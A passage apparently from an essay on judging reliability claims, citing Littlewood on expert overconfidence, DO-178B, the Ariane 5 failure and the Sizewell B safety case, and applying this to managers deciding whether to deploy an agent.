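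Littlewood cites a study which found that physicists tend to be overconfident, both individually and as a community. He also says that formal methods for combining different kinds of evidence help experts be consistent but do little to make them right. Competent engineers have built airliners that proved as safe as claimed in advance, but equally competent engineers worked on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 because of a software error.

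But relying on a system still involves a judgement about its risk, even if nobody states a number. Littlewood objects that readers of DO-178B can only assume that its recommended practices somehow justify a failure rate of one in a billion hours, although there is no evidence that they do. Similarly, if the company's managers switch the agent on, they are acting as if the risk is acceptable.

The calculations are more trustworthy for rejecting claims than for supporting them. The managers don't need accurate inputs to see that one clean year cannot justify 0.1%, or that a doubtful third premise limits the whole argument. Experts used numbers this way at Sizewell B. The main protection system was originally required to fail in no more than one emergency in 10,000. Before licensing, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. The engineers then re-examined the safety case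 for the whole power station and found that it did not need the stronger claim.
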